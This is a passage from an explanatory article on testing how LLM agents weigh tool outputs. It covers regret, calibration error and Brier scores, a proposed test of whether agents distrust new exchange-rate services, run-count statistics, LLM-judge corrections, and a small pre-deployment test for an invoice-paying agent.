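| Accuracy with correct returns | The harm done by too much suspicion | Whether the agent would notice an error |
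| Same task without evidence | Whether a bad tool is worse than none | How often the tool will be bad |
| Excess cost | What mistakes and needless checks cost | Tools whose true error rates nobody knows |
| Warning rate | Whether users hear about conflicts | False warnings, unless correct returns are also tested |
| Stated confidence | Whether the agent can tell strong answers from weak ones | Whether it acts on that confidence |

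*Excess cost*, which decision theorists call regret, is the expected total cost after the agent's choice minus the expected total cost after the best choice. Ranking agents by excess cost can give a different order from counting their mistakes. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash made all three choices correctly slightly more often than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Gemini's average excess cost was 3.7 percent of the gap between the best and worst options, compared with 1.2 percent for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's mistakes were more frequent but less costly.

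### Scoring stated confidence

Researchers usually score stated confidence in two ways. For *expected calibration error*, they sort answers into bands by confidence, often ten. In each band, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

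Suppose agents A, B and C each report 100 exchange rates and get 86 right. A is 99 percent sure of every rate. B is 95 percent sure of 80 rates, of which 76 are right, and 50 percent sure of the other 20, of which 10 are right. C is 86 percent sure of every rate. A wrong rate costs $50, and a check that catches every error costs $5, so the company checks any rate with a stated confidence below 90 percent.

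| Agent | Calibration error | Brier score | Cost of errors and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 0.137 | $700 |
| B | 0 | 0.088 | $300 |
| C | 0 | 0.120 | $500 |

A's confidence never triggers a check, so all 14 errors remain. B's confidence triggers 20 checks, which leave only four errors. Like B, C has zero calibration error, but its confidence gives the company no way to choose which rates to check, so the company checks all 100. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that agents like C can bring calibration error close to zero by always stating their average accuracy. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score differs between B and C.

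Calibration error also tends to fall as the number of answers grows, even if the model is no better calibrated (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). If a perfectly calibrated agent gives 20 answers at 90 percent confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about five percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score gets worse when the questions are harder, so it can compare agents only on the same questions.

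### A proposed test of newness

To find out whether agents discount a tool for being new, a researcher would have to change only the tool's history and keep the tool and its errors the same. Nobody appears to have run the test proposed below.

The agent receives an exchange rate for one invoice. It can pay at once, or first spend $2 on a check that catches 90 percent of errors. The prompt explains that similar services have been right 90 percent of the time, with the spread behind the Beta(9,1) prior, and that this one hasn't changed since its record began. The researcher then varies three things:

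- the service's age, which is either one week or one year
- its record of checked results, which is empty, 30 right out of 30, 25 right out of 30, or 300 right out of 300
- the loss from a wrong rate, which is $20, $50 or $500.

People usually mean both age and record when they call a tool "established", so the test has to vary them separately. A calibrated agent would make these choices:

| Checked record | Expected error rate | $20 loss | $50 loss | $500 loss |
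|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Accept | Check | Check |
| 30 right out of 30 | 2.5% | Accept | Accept | Check |
| 25 right out of 30 | 15% | Check | Check | Check |
| 300 right out of 300 | 0.3% | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Age isn't in the table because it should make no difference in any cell. A company could check 300 historical rates in the service's first week, and that record would be as informative as one that took a year to build. If an agent checks a week-old service more often than a year-old one with the same record and stakes, the difference measures how much the agent penalizes newness.

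Without the facts in the prompt, age could be real evidence. A service that has lasted a year probably doesn't crash every day, and a year-old record may describe a version that no longer exists. The prompt should rule out both inferences. The researcher should also try several wordings, because in the guessing game with colored chips, irrelevant details changed how much models relied on a source.

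The test also needs to vary the service's true reliability. An agent can't judge that from one invoice, so in a second part it would handle 50 invoices in a row and learn after each one whether the rate was right. The researcher would repeat this with services that are right 80, 90, 97 and 99.5 percent of the time, introducing each as new in half of the runs and as a year old in the other half.

A graph can then show true reliability along the bottom and the share of rates the agent accepts without checking up the side. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and the agent has no other evidence. If the agent accepts every answer, it will also be right 80 percent of the time. If it accepts a random 80 percent of the answers and reverses the rest, it will be right only 68 percent of the time. A well-calibrated agent's graph therefore need not be a diagonal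 line, with the share accepted equal to the tool's reliability.

The ideal line for acceptance is closer to a step than to the diagonal. With a $50 loss, an agent that knew the true reliability would check every rate from a service below 95.6 percent and none from a service above it. The step would be at 88.9 percent for a $20 loss and 99.6 percent for a $500 loss. Fifty results aren't enough to estimate reliability that precisely, so the researcher should compare the agent with a Beta model given the same results. The agent's stated confidence should follow the diagonal.

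The second part also guards against the possibility that an agent might treat a sentence about 30 correct rates differently from 30 correct rates it has received itself. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports a similar problem in its tests of whether agents recheck an environment that has changed since they gained their experience of it. Replacing the agents' own experience with hand-written histories changed the measured cost.

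### How many runs are enough

Agents can behave differently each time they do the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. An agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then differed by a phrase, and only one run solved the task. The researchers estimate that detecting a two-point improvement typically takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement about 36.

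For the newness test, suppose agents accept 70 percent of rates from the year-old service and 60 percent from the week-old one. A researcher would need about 360 invoices for each age to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Using the same invoices for both ages reduces the number, because differences between invoices then cancel out. If 14 percent of decisions switched from accepting to checking when the service was newer, and 4 percent switched the other way, about 140 invoices would be enough. Testing those invoices at both ages, for each of 12 combinations of record and loss, would take 3,360 runs per model. If age had no effect, at least one of the 12 comparisons would still look significant by chance about 46 percent of the time, so the researcher should choose the main comparison in advance.

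Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for using more tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. If it is 0.5, the 1,000 results from running 20 invoices 50 times each contain about as much information as 39 independent results. Yang and colleagues ran each question three times in their main experiments and grouped each question's runs when they calculated the margin of error.

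### Judges, obvious errors and missing evidence

When a model judges the answers, its mistakes affect the results. In Yang and colleagues' check of 200 search answers, people found that 31 had adopted the planted error. The model judge flagged 28 of those and no others. If it missed adoptions at the same rate throughout, the true average adoption rate for plausible search errors would be about 75 percent instead of the reported 68 percent. But 31 cases are too few for a precise correction, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 90 percent.

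*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this kind of correction and margins of error that reflect the size of the human-labeled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections can fail when that sample is small or unrepresentative, or when the judge makes different mistakes on different models. People should therefore label some answers from every model and condition. The judge also shouldn't see whether the prompt called the tool new.

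Avoiding AI judges is safer where possible. A program can score an answer such as an exchange rate, though it can also make mistakes. Soni labeled answers by majority vote among a program and two AI judges. The average pass rate was 71 percent with the program alone and 75 percent with the vote, partly because the program missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

Planted errors also have to be moderately hard to spot. One of the invented answers in the search experiment replaced the year 1971 with 54543. If every agent rejects an error like that, or every agent accepts a subtler one, the test can't show whether newness matters. A researcher can try the errors on a few agents first and keep those that some accept and others reject. The errors should also resemble the tool's likely faults, such as returning last Friday's rate or reversing a currency pair.

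If the agent's only source returns a believable wrong rate and it can't check, accepting the rate may be the best it can do. Researchers should report such cases separately from those where a check was available. They can also test whether an agent notices that it lacks evidence. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ only in the key information, so a model should answer after reading one and decline after reading the other. For the invoice agent, one version could give today's rate with its date and the other the same rate with no date. An agent that always pays or never pays would get one of the two wrong.

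### A smaller test before connecting a tool

The invoice company can't afford thousands of runs for one exchange-rate service, but it can run a smaller test in a copy of its system that can't send payments:

1. Have the agent query the new service, with its normal permissions, for 60 past invoices whose correct rates appear on bank statements. This tests the service and the connection.
2. Replay 30 of the invoices with correct rates, then again with likely errors. This tests the agent.
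3. Run the same 30 with the new service switched off, to see whether the agent does better without it than with wrong rates.
4. Repeat the second step with the service described as a year old and fully checked, to see whether the description affects the agent at all.

In every run, the company should record whether the agent paid, checked, held the payment or warned anyone. It can save money by repeating only the invoices where the agent's behavior is still uncertain. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept a Beta estimate for each task and always ran the task they expected to reduce overall uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43 to 44 percent fewer runs than spreading the runs evenly across tasks. The method helped little on a set of harmful requests because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of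 them.

Suppose the agent accepts 29 of the 30 correct rates and 18 of the 30 wrong ones, and holds the payment whenever it rejects a rate. If the new service is wrong 10 percent of the time, the agent would pay about six wrong amounts per 100 invoices and hold seven payments. At $50 per wrong amount and $10 per held payment, the cost would be $370. Thirty trials are too few to measure the adoption rate precisely, so the cost could be anywhere from about $300 to $430. If the bookkeeper instead checked every rate, at $2 each, and caught nine errors in ten, the cost would be $250. The company should therefore start with the bookkeeper's checks.
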